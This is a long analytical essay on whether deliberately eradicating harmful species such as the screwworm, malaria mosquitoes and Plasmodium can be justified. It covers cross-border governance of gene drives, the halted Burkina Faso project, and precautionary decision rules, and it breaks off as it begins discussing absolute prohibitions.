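The test depends on whether a harm has another remedy, whatever its severity, so even a moderate harm can pass, and passing cannot be sufficient by itself. *Study finds ethical justification to eradicate certain harmful species*, a summary from one co-author's university, Texas A&M, lists seven conditions that include extreme suffering, low ecological impact and the involvement of local communities. It also requires that the species threaten the survival of others, which the paper never alleges of the screwworm. Read as a strict checklist, the summary would therefore rule out the one extinction that most of the authors accept.

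### Does a slow or unfunded alternative count?

Whether it is right to eliminate a malaria-carrying mosquito species depends on the alternatives, which have saved lives but have not yet ended malaria where it kills the most people. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that 14 million deaths were averted between 2000 and 2024, partly by malaria programmes and partly by other changes such as rising living standards. WHO has certified 47 countries as free of malaria, and none needed to make a mosquito species fully extinct. By 2026, 25 countries were introducing malaria vaccines, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). According to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), Burkina Faso, one of the worst-affected countries, reported that malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025.

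But the world as a whole is falling behind on malaria. There were 282 million cases in 2024, about 9 million more than the year before, and the death rate was more than three times the global target. Spending reached $3.9 billion, against a 2025 target of $9.3 billion. WHO has found confirmed or suspected drug resistance in at least eight African countries, and mosquitoes in 48 countries resist the main insecticide used on nets. Donors then cut funding abruptly in 2025, according to The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026). Cases in southern Africa have risen over the past two years, as Jaishree Raman writes in allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026).

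If the necessity test counts any alternative that could work in principle, a wealthy government can oppose extinction by pointing to bed nets that it refuses to pay for. But governments could make an extinction "necessary" by cutting the health budget if the test ignored every unfunded alternative. It would be fairer to count an alternative to the extent that someone has committed to provide it, and to expect those who reject extinction because of that alternative to help pay for it.

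Extinction has to meet the same standard of practicality, and it currently does not. The review *Emerging trends in genome editing of wild animals* found no case in which a genome-edited mosquito had reached an experimental field release. Eliminating *Anopheles gambiae* would also not be enough to end malaria. *Anopheles funestus* is another of Africa's most efficient carriers, and WHO reports that a third species, *Anopheles stephensi*, has invaded nine African countries. Participants in the 2017 workshop agreed that it was unrealistic to expect any single technology to end transmission.

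Only the additional deaths that extinction would prevent count against sparing the mosquito, and they may be far fewer than the total. Suppose existing measures would bring deaths down steadily from 610,000 a year to zero over 30 years. About 9 million people would die in that time. If a gene drive that ended the species arrived after ten years and halved the remaining deaths, it would save about 2 million of them. If a drive that only suppressed the mosquitoes could save 1.9 million, refusing full extinction would mean 100,000 more deaths, which is still terrible but a small fraction of 9 million.

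Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”*, argue that gene drives designed to stay local, a gentler genetic option, are too expensive and too hard to scale up to eliminate malaria in Africa. Both work for a malaria initiative at the University of California, so they have an interest in the question as well as expertise. If they are right, eliminating malaria in Africa would require a drive that spreads widely. It would still not require an extinction if the drive could make mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite without reducing their numbers. The hazard would then be the spread itself. The review *Reinventing malaria control* warns that the ecological effects of self-spreading genetic changes are hard to predict and could be irreversible.

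The refusal to endorse the mosquito's extinction is right for now, mainly because extinction is not yet feasible and would not be enough. Progress with alternatives such as bed nets is a weaker reason. If extinction became feasible and would clearly save many more lives than suppression, while health programmes kept missing their targets, the existence of those alternatives would no longer be an adequate reason to refuse.

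### The same test for the screwworm

The Hastings essay overstates the case when it says nothing else can relieve the suffering screwworms cause. Sterile flies kept screwworms out of most of North America for decades. Ranchers can inspect wounds and change when they brand or tag animals, and the US Food and Drug Administration has issued emergency authorisations for antiparasitic animal drugs. Kaebnick and colleagues note that infections are hard to treat, and nobody can treat most wild animals, but these measures do reduce the harm.

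A more defensible claim is that only full extinction would end the harm everywhere and for good, which is a demanding standard. The paper accepts alternatives for malaria that could eventually end the harm but have not yet done so, while it sets aside a screwworm control method that worked across a continent because its effect did not last.

How far the resurgence supports full extinction depends on why the sterile-fly barrier failed. If such barriers eventually fail however well governments maintain them, only full extinction will give lasting relief. If this one failed because governments let it weaken, better funding might be enough for North and Central America, though a barrier in Panama would still not protect animals south of it. The *Science* paper draws its conclusion from the resurgence without examining the cause of the failure.

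On balance, the screwworm still passes the test more convincingly than the mosquito. Nobody has proposed a way to make the fly harmless while leaving it in the wild, because its larvae live by eating their hosts. But extinction is necessary only if the goal is to end the harm throughout the fly's range, so a government that cares only about its own cattle cannot justify extinction this way.

The last screwworms would probably live in the breeding centres that supply sterile flies. While those colonies survived, people could in principle return the species to the wild, so its extinction there would be less final. Flies could also escape from the colonies. The governments that held them would have to choose whether to destroy them, a choice the World Health Assembly has debated for the remaining smallpox virus stocks since the 1990s. They would do well to settle who will decide, and by what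 date, before the last wild fly dies.

### The parasite's own extinction

Eliminating *Plasmodium* to spare the mosquito would still be deliberate extinction, and more than one species of *Plasmodium* causes human malaria. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledge this, but call the parasite's extinction "more easily justified" and discuss it only briefly. They observe that many Westerners, too, might value the parasite less than its mosquito host.

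That observation describes an attitude but doesn't justify it. Western conservationists often hold that all species have equal intrinsic value, and anyone who believes this cannot assume that eradicating the parasite instead of the insect avoids the moral objection. Rolston's argument also seems to apply to *Plasmodium*, since it too is a form of life with a long history.

There are better reasons for that conclusion. When a parasite depends on human hosts, no remedy can end the infection everywhere without also ending the species in the wild. Views based on the welfare of individuals give no ground for objection either, because a single-celled organism almost certainly feels nothing. The eradication of smallpox is also a precedent, and Güell remarks that almost everyone is proud of it, although one could call it a loss of biodiversity.

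The paper does not address what should happen to laboratory stocks of *Plasmodium* if malaria is eradicated. Eradicating smallpox left the same question open about the stored virus. Someone who believes that the parasite has intrinsic value, or that scientists may need it later, could support its extinction in the wild and still want to keep samples.

### Dislike of parasites

Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that their willingness to wipe out the screwworm, and to risk the extinction of malaria mosquitoes, may partly reflect a dislike of parasites or a low regard for simpler animals. They point out that conservationists already show such a preference when they rid endangered animals of parasites that live on no other host, such as the condor louse.

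The pattern of verdicts gives some support to this suspicion. Mammals receive the strictest protection, insects less, and a single-celled parasite almost none. This resembles the medieval "great chain of being", a ranking of creatures from lowest to highest that most Western scholars now reject. Some African philosophical traditions defend a hierarchy of existence, so the ranking is not obviously a mistake, but anyone who relies on it should argue for it openly.

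However, disgust cannot be the whole explanation. The authors would not accept even a small risk to rats, which many people loathe. The necessity test also distinguishes the screwworm from the mosquito regardless of how people feel about either.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that there are reasons to favour the extinction of predatory species, because it would reduce the suffering of their prey. Wienhues and colleagues report that other ethicists raise practical difficulties and object to such interventions in nature. But a lion cannot live without killing, so predation would pass the necessity test at least as easily as screwworm infestation. People who would eradicate the screwworm but keep the lion therefore need a further reason.

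People who would eliminate the screwworm but spare lions can argue that losing a major predator can transform the populations it hunts, while no one has found a comparable effect from losing the screwworm. This is a reasonable argument, and research could confirm or overturn it. They can also say that people treasure lions. On Sandler's account this too is a genuine reason, but it makes a species' survival depend partly on its appeal to humans. To check for that bias, reviewers could assess each animal's harms, its ecological role and the alternatives to eliminating it before learning which animal it is, then explain any change in their verdict afterwards.

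## Who should decide on a gene drive that crosses borders?

Even if a government has good reasons to suppress or eliminate a mosquito species, the species may also live in other countries. A gene drive released in one country could spread to its neighbours and persist long after the project ended, and nobody could remove the modified insects from the wild. In August 2026, Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reported that nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. Governments therefore still have time to decide who may authorise a release and who may refuse one.

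### What a neighbour would receive

Developers of gene drives against malaria aim either to suppress a mosquito population until it collapses or to leave it in place but alter the mosquitoes so they cannot transmit the parasite. Some proposed drives would stay local or fade unless people kept releasing insects, while others would spread from a modest release.

| Aim | If meant to stay local or fade | If meant to spread |
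|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Fewer mosquitoes in one area, which would probably recover once releases stopped | Fewer mosquitoes across the range, and possibly the end of the species |
| Alteration | Less transmission in one area for a time | A lasting genetic change across the range, with the species still present |

A neighbouring country has more reason to ask how far a gene drive will spread than whether it suppresses or alters the mosquitoes, even though suppression sounds more drastic. If a local suppression goes wrong, mosquitoes from outside the area can repopulate it. An alteration that spreads spares the species but could permanently change every population the modified insects reach, including those in countries that never agreed to it. The altered mosquitoes would also still bite people, and Think Global Health asks what would happen if the target species carried other diseases.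 It also asks what would happen if climate change shifted the mosquitoes' range after a government had approved a release. In that case, even a careful list of the affected countries could be out of date within a few decades.

A government that regretted a release of gene-drive mosquitoes could withdraw the permit, but the mosquitoes would go on breeding. It might try to counter the first genetic change with a second, but that would have its own uncertainties and would not restore the original wild population.

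The benefits would cross borders too. A country with a weak health service might gain protection from malaria that it could never have paid for, so a neighbour that blocked a release would also be making a decision that affected children in other countries.

### What the international rules require

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) is the main treaty that deals with gene drives. In 2018 its member governments stopped short of a moratorium but agreed to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a scientific risk assessment of the particular case and with measures in place to limit harm. They also agreed that governments should, where appropriate and in line with national law, seek or obtain the free, prior and informed consent of the Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. This wording gives governments considerable discretion.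 For example, a government could ask for consent, be refused, go ahead anyway and still say that it had sought consent.

The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under the Convention, covers genetically modified organisms that cross borders. Its parties are 173 states and the European Union. If a country learns of a release that may lead to an unintended crossing with significant harmful effects, it must notify and consult the states at risk, but it does not need their permission. A government convinced its mosquitoes would do only good might conclude it had no duty to notify anyone.

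In 2024 the Protocol's parties adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Convention's parties also adopted a decision on synthetic biology, the wider field to which gene drives belong. The decision, *Synthetic biology* (CBD, 2024), includes terms of reference for a group of technical experts. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which favours such research, called the year's agreements a "turning point" in its *Outcome Statement* (2024).

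Governments prepared their next decision at two meetings in Nairobi in July and August 2026, attended by more than 1,000 delegates and observers, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). They made little progress at the first meeting, which dealt with scientific advice. Third World Network (2026), which is critical of the technology, reported that delegates left major differences unresolved. In their draft, even a proposal that the expert group should meet in person at least once was in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed (CBD (2026)). The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity circulated text under which a preparatory meeting would consider the experts' findings before the 2028 conference, with a view to drafting a decision then (IIFB (2026)).

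The 2026 conference ended in Yerevan on 31 October. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms among the subjects on which governments negotiated decisions. The announcement does not give the terms of those decisions or mention gene drives, so it is not evidence that the parties banned or approved gene drives.

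National governments decide whether to approve or forbid a particular release. Neither the 2018 conditions nor the 2024 guidance gives an international body that power, and the United States, where some of the developers work, is not a party to the Convention.

### The vote on a moratorium

Opponents of releases also appealed to the IUCN, whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations. Its resolutions do not bind governments, but they show what conservationists will support. IUCN members voted on two motions about synthetic biology at their congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025.

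IUCN's members adopted Motion 087, which IUCN (2025) announced as the first global policy on synthetic biology and nature conservation. It covers conservation projects and any uses in medicine, agriculture and industry that could affect nature, so a gene drive against malaria falls within its scope. Members rejected Motion 133, which proposed a moratorium. A campaigners' report published by GMWatch (2025) gives the margin as a single vote. Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic methods in conservation, also describes the defeat as narrow in *Innovation Wins* (2025) and puts support for the adopted policy at 88 per cent.

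A later version of the rejected motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), kept the title but softened the wording. It called on members to "only consider the release" of products of such engineering under limits, which would have left room for some releases. The one-vote margin therefore does not measure support for an outright ban, although Revive & Restore called the motion a "blanket moratorium".

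If roughly the same members voted on both motions, with 88 per cent supporting the policy and about half supporting the moratorium, at least a third must have voted for both. Those members probably wanted a policy to govern the technology and a strong presumption against using it in the wild, so the 88 per cent does not measure enthusiasm for gene drives either.

The motion also stated that genetic engineering of wild species in natural ecosystems "is irreversible". That is too broad, since some modifications would fade when releases stopped. A motion limited to changes designed to spread would have had a better argument and might have gained one more vote.

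### Testing in stages

WHO recommends testing genetically modified mosquitoes gradually, in the four phases set out in its guidance framework, last revised in 2021. Researchers begin in the laboratory, then run confined trials in large cages or at isolated sites, then make open releases of increasing size. If a health ministry then adopts the method, the fourth phase is monitoring, which continues for as long as the method is in use. At the end of each phase, developers and regulators decide whether the results justify going on.

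For most health products, this sequence keeps early mistakes small. Researchers who find a fault in a new bed net can collect the nets. But the first open release of a spreading gene drive might be the full deployment, because the insects would not stay within the trial site. Using an isolated site helps only while it remains isolated, and one boat or lorry carrying mosquitoes could end that isolation.

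Think Global Health reports that gene-drive mosquitoes have devastated captive populations of Africa's main malaria carriers, and that scientists in Tanzania have shown under containment that altered mosquitoes can hinder the parasite's development. But caged experiments can't show how the genetic change would spread through a region or affect other wildlife. Finding that out would require what Fisher and Hanemann described as dependent learning, which comes only from taking the action itself, in this case a release that may be irreversible.

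Before releasing a gene drive, developers can release modified mosquitoes that do not carry one. These releases show how the insects survive in the wild and whether monitoring works, and they give regulators and villagers some experience of dealing with the developers, but they do not show how a gene drive would spread.

The African Union's panel on emerging technologies was more favourable to gene drives than the supporters of Motion 133. In a 2018 report, *Gene Drives for Malaria Control and Elimination in Africa*, it recommended that African governments support the technology's development and build the capacity to regulate it. The Union's development agency has since published guidance on analysing the risks of modified mosquitoes. But a continental panel cannot license a release, and regional arrangements are limited. Malaria Consortium's *Critical conversations on genetic control strategies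 for malaria control in East Africa* notes that the region has no common framework and warns that mosquitoes crossing borders could cause diplomatic trouble.

### How Burkina Faso stopped a project

Target Malaria, a consortium of African, European and North American institutions with money from the Gates Foundation, had worked in Burkina Faso for 13 years. In July 2025 the national biosafety agency and the environmental assessment agency responded favourably to its request to release modified male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. A health research ethics committee also approved the request, and Target Malaria says that the communities at its field sites agreed. On 11 August the consortium made one small release, in the village of Souroukoudingan.

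A week later the authorities sealed the facilities that housed the mosquitoes. On 22 August the government ordered the project to stop all activities nationwide. The research ministry said that all remaining samples would be destroyed under a set protocol, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*.

The reasons for the order are unclear. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, reported that the ministry gave none in its announcement. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, reported that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, after a disinformation campaign and a raid on the project's facilities. Both reports could be accurate if officials gave their reasons elsewhere. A national coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. Politics may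 also have contributed, since EWN's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025), an AFP report, described Target Malaria as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. Nobody outside the government can say how much each of these factors mattered.

Patinvoh wrote that the ministry had announced the project's definitive end, whereas Target Malaria calls it a suspension and describes Burkina Faso's research as a foundation for future progress. A year later, the consortium was still working in Uganda, with strains that carry no gene drive, and no releases were planned there. Equatorial Guinea has partnered with the University of California Malaria Initiative and is considering gene drives as part of its malaria strategy.

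The government could stop the project within two weeks of the release because sealing the laboratory prevented further releases and the insects already released in Souroukoudingan carried nothing designed to spread. If they had carried a spreading gene drive, the same order would have closed the laboratory but would not have stopped the drive from spreading in the wild. Even destroying the samples was probably a modest loss, provided that other laboratories in the consortium held the same strain.

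The case also shows that official approval may not be enough to keep a project going. Two agencies and an ethics committee had approved the project and the villages had agreed to it, but it had neither broad public backing nor the support of the people in power. None of the accounts describes the villages taking part in the decision to stop. A national government is entitled to halt a trial on its territory, but other countries can learn little from a raid followed by an order without stated reasons, and the project's scientists have no objection they can answer.

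### Consent from people who cannot opt out

A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but a family that objects to modified mosquitoes cannot opt out if the rest of the village accepts them, because the insects will enter its house anyway. Developers therefore seek the agreement of communities. This makes it important who speaks for a community and whether dissenters get a hearing.

Agreement from a few villages can justify a trial whose effects stay in those villages, but not the release of a gene drive that would reach people hundreds of kilometres away. The further a change can spread, the less it can be justified by the consent of the people it reaches first. Those people still have the strongest claim to be asked first, because they would face any harm before anyone else.

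People also need to know that they have a decision to make. A commentary on Springer Nature's research community site, *On the question of gene drives, “Africa will have the ultimate say”*, asks whether Ugandans are aware of the debate, which may soon centre on them. Malaria Consortium calls for engagement with communities, governments and regulators at every stage, but it also wants public information to explain how the benefits could outweigh the risks. That may well be true, but an organiser who starts from that conclusion is asking for support, and people have a real decision only if they can say no.

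*Ugandan stakeholder hopes and concerns about gene drive mosquitoes for malaria control* (Hartley, Smith and colleagues, 2021) draws on 19 in-depth interviews from 2019. The participants' hopes were almost all about preventing malaria. Their concerns were broader and included whether the mosquitoes would work, what effects testing and deployment might have, and how their use would be governed. The researchers concluded that international guidelines are useful but that decisions about risk must rest on local knowledge. Nineteen interviews with stakeholders cannot show what share of Ugandans would accept a release, but they do show that a risk assessment confined to ecology would leave out much of what worried the people interviewed.

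Think Global Health suggests that developers supply the mosquitoes and safety data, independent African-led groups run the trials, and national authorities approve them. Neither developers nor funders would control the trials, own the evidence or lead public communication. This would remove a conflict of interest and might have made the Burkina Faso project harder to portray as a foreign scheme, but each country would still decide alone.

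Indigenous peoples have a distinct claim, because international standards recognise their right to give or withhold consent to projects that affect their lands. At Yerevan, the parties agreed on operating rules for a new permanent body on Article 8(j), the part of the Convention that concerns the knowledge and practices of Indigenous peoples and local communities. This gives them a regular place in the negotiations but no veto over a release. Several African governments also dispute which of their citizens count as Indigenous, so a rule that protected only recognised Indigenous groups could leave out many of the villages where malaria is worst.

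### Sovereignty on both sides of a border

Opponents and supporters of testing both appeal to national sovereignty. Third World Network wants accurate information so that governments can make "informed and sovereign decisions", and Think Global Health wants African countries to test gene drives and decide for themselves. The two positions are compatible for a trial that stays within one country, but once the mosquitoes can cross a border, a country that approves their release overrides a neighbour that refuses it.

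Suppose ten countries share a mosquito, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a proposed gene drive. If any one of them may release it alone, the chance that at least one releases a harmful drive is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The more parties are free to act alone, the more likely it is that one will act on a mistaken judgement. But if all ten must agree, the chance that at least one blocks a drive that would have saved lives is also about 65 per cent.

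A rule that required six of the ten to agree would make either mistake less than 1 per cent of the time if the countries erred independently. In practice they would read the same reports and hear the same lobbyists, so their errors would tend to coincide. Voting makes a good decision more likely, but a majority that is right about the science may still impose a permanent change on a country that refused it.

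One workable compromise would be to require agreement from every country the gene drive is likely to reach soon. Each country would have to reply by a deadline and give reasons if it refused. Its neighbours could then fairly ask what it would do about malaria instead. Without a deadline, one government could block a release indefinitely by not replying, much as the lack of consensus at the World Health Assembly has kept the remaining smallpox virus from being destroyed.

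### The claims of the rest of the world

People far from Africa's malaria zones may also want a say, particularly if a gene drive might eliminate a species. They have some claim to one. If the species has value in itself, or if later generations might have reason to miss it, its loss matters beyond the countries where it lives. Motion 133 invoked the intrinsic value of biological diversity.

Refusing a gene drive against malaria would do very little harm to people far away. The United States eliminated malaria in the early 1950s, Europe recorded no locally acquired cases in 2015, and WHO certified China malaria-free in 2021. If people in these places could veto an African malaria programme, they would be protecting something they value while other people's children bore the harm.

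It seems reasonable that the further a gene drive's effects could reach, the more people should have a say in it. If it would suppress mosquitoes only locally and then fade, the decision is mainly a matter for the villages concerned and their government. If it would spread an alteration, it concerns every country in the mosquito's likely range. A drive that could plausibly end the species concerns everyone, though the people who would suffer or die if it were refused still have the strongest claim. On this view, distant publics have little standing to block a trial that can be undone, but they have good reason to ask how its sponsors know that it can be.

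The hard part is deciding which category a proposal belongs in. Its developers know the most about it, but they also gain from describing it as local. Reviewers should therefore classify it instead, and the neighbouring countries should help choose them.

### When a government can still change its mind

A country could combine a moratorium, case-by-case approval and staged release, although they are often presented as competing policies. They differ most in which options remain open after each step.

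| Step | Moratorium on releases | Case-by-case approval | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and cage tests | Work can continue, and governments can lift the ban | Regulators can refuse the next application | Researchers can stop and destroy the insects |
| Field trial without a gene drive | Blocked only if the ban covers all modified wild species | Regulators can withdraw permission, and the change should fade | The same, with results to guide the next decision |
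| First open release of a spreading drive | Blocked while the ban lasts | Last chance to refuse | Last chance to refuse, with more evidence |
| After it has spread | Too late for a new ban to help | Regulators can stop only further releases | Monitoring can detect harm but not undo it |

A moratorium keeps the wild population as it is, and a later government can lift it. But lifting it cannot undo the malaria deaths that a gene drive would have prevented, and trained teams may disperse if the moratorium is long. It also restrains only those who accept it. As with the smallpox stocks, much depends on whether the moratorium expires on a fixed date or lasts until everyone agrees to lift it.

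Unlike a general ban, case-by-case approval lets a regulator distinguish between genetic changes that fade and those that spread. But each application goes to one national authority, which may give little weight to harm abroad. A regulator may also approve a series of small steps without considering whether the country wants the end result.

Staged release produces the best evidence, but it can mislead people about how long they have to decide, because the four phases seem to allow turning back at any point. For a spreading gene drive, the last chance to turn back is before the first open release, which comes well before the phase called deployment. Any country that wants a say must have it by then, and the villages around the trial site need to know that the trial they are agreeing to cannot be undone.

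The three approaches could work in sequence. Laboratory work and field trials without gene drives could go ahead case by case, under national rules and with local consent. Releases of spreading drives would remain under a moratorium that expired on a set date unless governments renewed it. An exception would require a risk assessment from independent reviewers and the agreement of the countries in the drive's likely path. Governments could reverse any of these decisions until a drive was released under an exception.

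## Should some eliminations be ruled out whatever the benefit?

A moratorium with exceptions still permits an elimination when the expected benefit is large enough. Some ethicists and economists want firmer rules for irreversible acts. Their proposals range from precautionary principles, which call for protective action before science is certain of a harm, to absolute prohibitions, which no benefit can override.

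### Weak and strong precaution

Precautionary principles vary in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak one, which says that governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread Statement, which covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest versions forbid an activity until science shows that it will do no damage. The president of Friends of the Earth presented one of these to a US Senate committee in 2002.

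Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak versions of the principle as a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before paying for anything. He objects that the strong versions lead "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids them all. A regulator who is slow to approve new drugs protects patients from bad ones but also deprives them of good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

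Suppose a health ministry must decide whether to release a gene drive that would probably end a species of malaria mosquito. Nobody can prove that the loss would do no lasting damage, so strong precaution forbids the release. But if the ministry refuses, children whom the gene drive might have saved will die. That is also a threat to human health, and the evidence for it is much better, so strong precaution forbids the refusal too. Suppressing the mosquitoes in one region would reduce both dangers without removing either, so strong precaution would forbid that as well.

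Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. Both tendencies favour refusing to eliminate mosquitoes, because a damaged ecosystem would be a loss that somebody had caused, while malaria deaths are already part of the status quo. This explains why refusing can feel cautious, but it does not show that refusing is wrong.

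A defender could answer that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so the precautionary principle should apply only to releasing the insects. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this answer. People mostly use the principle to justify regulation, and a government that regulates is acting. A law against gene drives is therefore an act, and it may have victims. The answer works better for a ministry that passes no law and never releases the insects. But then the argument rests on the distinction between killing and letting die, and the precautionary principle adds nothing to it.

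### Judging by the worst case

Another way to make precaution workable is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option yields either 7 or 6 and the other yields either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first option, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15.

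Ignoring probabilities is more reasonable when nobody has any. If an analyst instead treats every possibility as equally likely, the answer depends on how the possibilities are listed. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, imagine a dam that might cool a river enough to wipe out a species of fish. If the possibilities are extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is one half. But the fish could survive either because the water stays warm enough or because new spawning grounds form, and listing these separately reduces the chance of extinction to one third.

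Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who writes about climate change, would use maximin only in suitable cases. He borrows his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and develops them in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

- Nobody can estimate the likelihood of the outcomes with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
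- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions he set out in 2004. Stabilising emissions might cost 2 per cent of world output, which matters little compared with a possible catastrophe. He replies that critics of precaution often show only that the conditions do not hold in a particular case, which is not an objection to the principle itself.

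The mosquito decision does not meet Gardiner's conditions. By being cautious, the ministry would give up children's lives, and it can't care little about those. Caution also doesn't guarantee a tolerable result, because malaria will keep killing people if other measures fail. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply here, so it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes but doesn't help the ministry decide.

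Steel's broader complaint is that easy cases teach us little about hard ones, because almost any sensible rule recommends a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner has even captured the easy cases, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better. Gardiner's conditions are still a useful check on arguments from a worst case. An official who wants to block a gene drive because it *might* ruin an ecosystem should have to say whether that outcome is realistic and how much the country would lose by avoiding it.

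Cautious people can also disagree about which choice is the cautious one. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the encyclopedia, a lake seems to be dying and a chemical treatment might save it. The treatment might also be unnecessary or useless, and it would harm animals that drink from the lake. Suppose the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5.

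| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake would recover anyway | Lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the lake | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people would leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome of doing so is −12, compared with −17 for treating it. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each choice with the best one available in the same circumstances and favors the choice with the smallest maximum shortfall. Under this rule people would treat the lake, because treating it could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, whereas doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than treating it.

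Like the treatment, a gene drive against malaria could turn out worse than the disease alone, because it might fail to stop malaria and also damage the ecosystem. Without Gardiner's conditions, maximin would rule out any remedy that might fail and has side effects, including many medical treatments. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a milder approach that gives worst cases extra weight without letting them decide everything. A ministry that used this approach would have to give extra weight to the failure of bed nets and vaccines as well as to ecological collapse.

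### Precaution that passes its own test

Steel offers a fuller reply to Sunstein. He holds that any use of the principle has three adjustable parts: how much evidence of a threat is enough, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution to take. He adds two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

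If the ministry's version of the precautionary principle bans anything that could possibly do irreversible harm, it rules out the gene drive. But it also rules out the ban itself, which could do irreversible harm through the deaths it allowed, so the ministry can't use this version. The ministry could instead take precautions only against threats that are well supported by evidence and could kill very large numbers of people. Malaria meets that standard and no known effect of losing the mosquito does, so this version supports strong action against malaria without ruling out the gene drive. Efficiency is then a reason to choose the gentlest sufficient measure, so if nets, vaccines and local suppression would be enough, the species should survive.

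This answers the charge that precaution must forbid everything, but it does not settle which harms count. A ministry that cared only about extinctions could adopt the rule "ban anything that might end a species". Banning the gene drive would be consistent with that rule, because the ban would not end a species. Steel would presumably object that this ignores the children's deaths. He criticises the philosopher Per Sandin on similar grounds, for suggesting that people should judge a precaution only against the danger that prompted it. But once the ministry counts both harms, it must decide how bad an extinction is compared with children's deaths, which consistency does not determine.

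*The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) rejects a formal argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that no precautionary decision rule can be coherent.

### Protect unless the cost is unacceptable

Conservation economists have a rule that starts from the comparison Steel leaves open. In 1952 Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a *safe minimum standard* for renewable resources such as species and groundwater, which requires people to keep each resource above the level at which its decline would become uneconomic to reverse. He thought society should meet the standard "under all conditions", though as cheaply as possible (Seidl and Tisdell 2000, *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*). Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, added the exception that most economists now associate with the rule, which allows extinction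 if the social costs of avoiding it are unacceptably large.

Under the standard, unlike in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a small net gain can't justify an extinction. Two of its supporters, Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, wanted to stop people from giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef. They would allow an exception only after a special and searching decision process. Bishop and Scott call the standard a "soft constraint". Analysts first assume that the species will survive and estimate what that would cost, and society then decides whether the cost is too high.

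Some economists doubt that losing one species could cost enough to justify special treatment. One estimate put the value of an additional species to drug research at only about $33,000. Bishop and Scott reply that this figure leaves out the value of species to farming and energy and their role in supporting life, and that it depends heavily on how easily one drug can replace another.

The theoretical case for the standard is weaker than its intuitive appeal suggests. Ciriacy-Wantrup compared it to a cautious strategy in a game against nature, but Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that two equally plausible games give opposite answers. Suppose people know that a plant could cure a disease but not whether the disease will strike. The worst result of losing the plant is an incurable epidemic, so a cautious player keeps it. Now suppose the disease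 is certain to strike but the plant may not cure it. The worst result of keeping the plant is to pay for its protection and suffer the epidemic anyway, so the same player lets it go. Support for the standard therefore has to rest on a judgement about what people owe to later generations.

For malaria mosquitoes, the standard and the necessity test give the same answer in the two extreme cases. Both protect the species while extinction is unfeasible, and would stop protecting it if extinction could clearly save hundreds of thousands of children whom no other measure would save.

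Between those extremes, someone must judge what cost is unacceptable. The economist Ulrich Hampicke, whose argument Seidl and Tisdell report, asked *for whom* it is unacceptable. He thought that in many poor countries a fairer distribution of wealth would remove the conflict.

### Absolute prohibitions

Under an absolute prohibition, nobody judges the cost. If the rule is never to end a species on purpose, a ministry can always obey it by refusing the release. The rule avoids paralysis only by giving no weight to the people who die because of the refusal.

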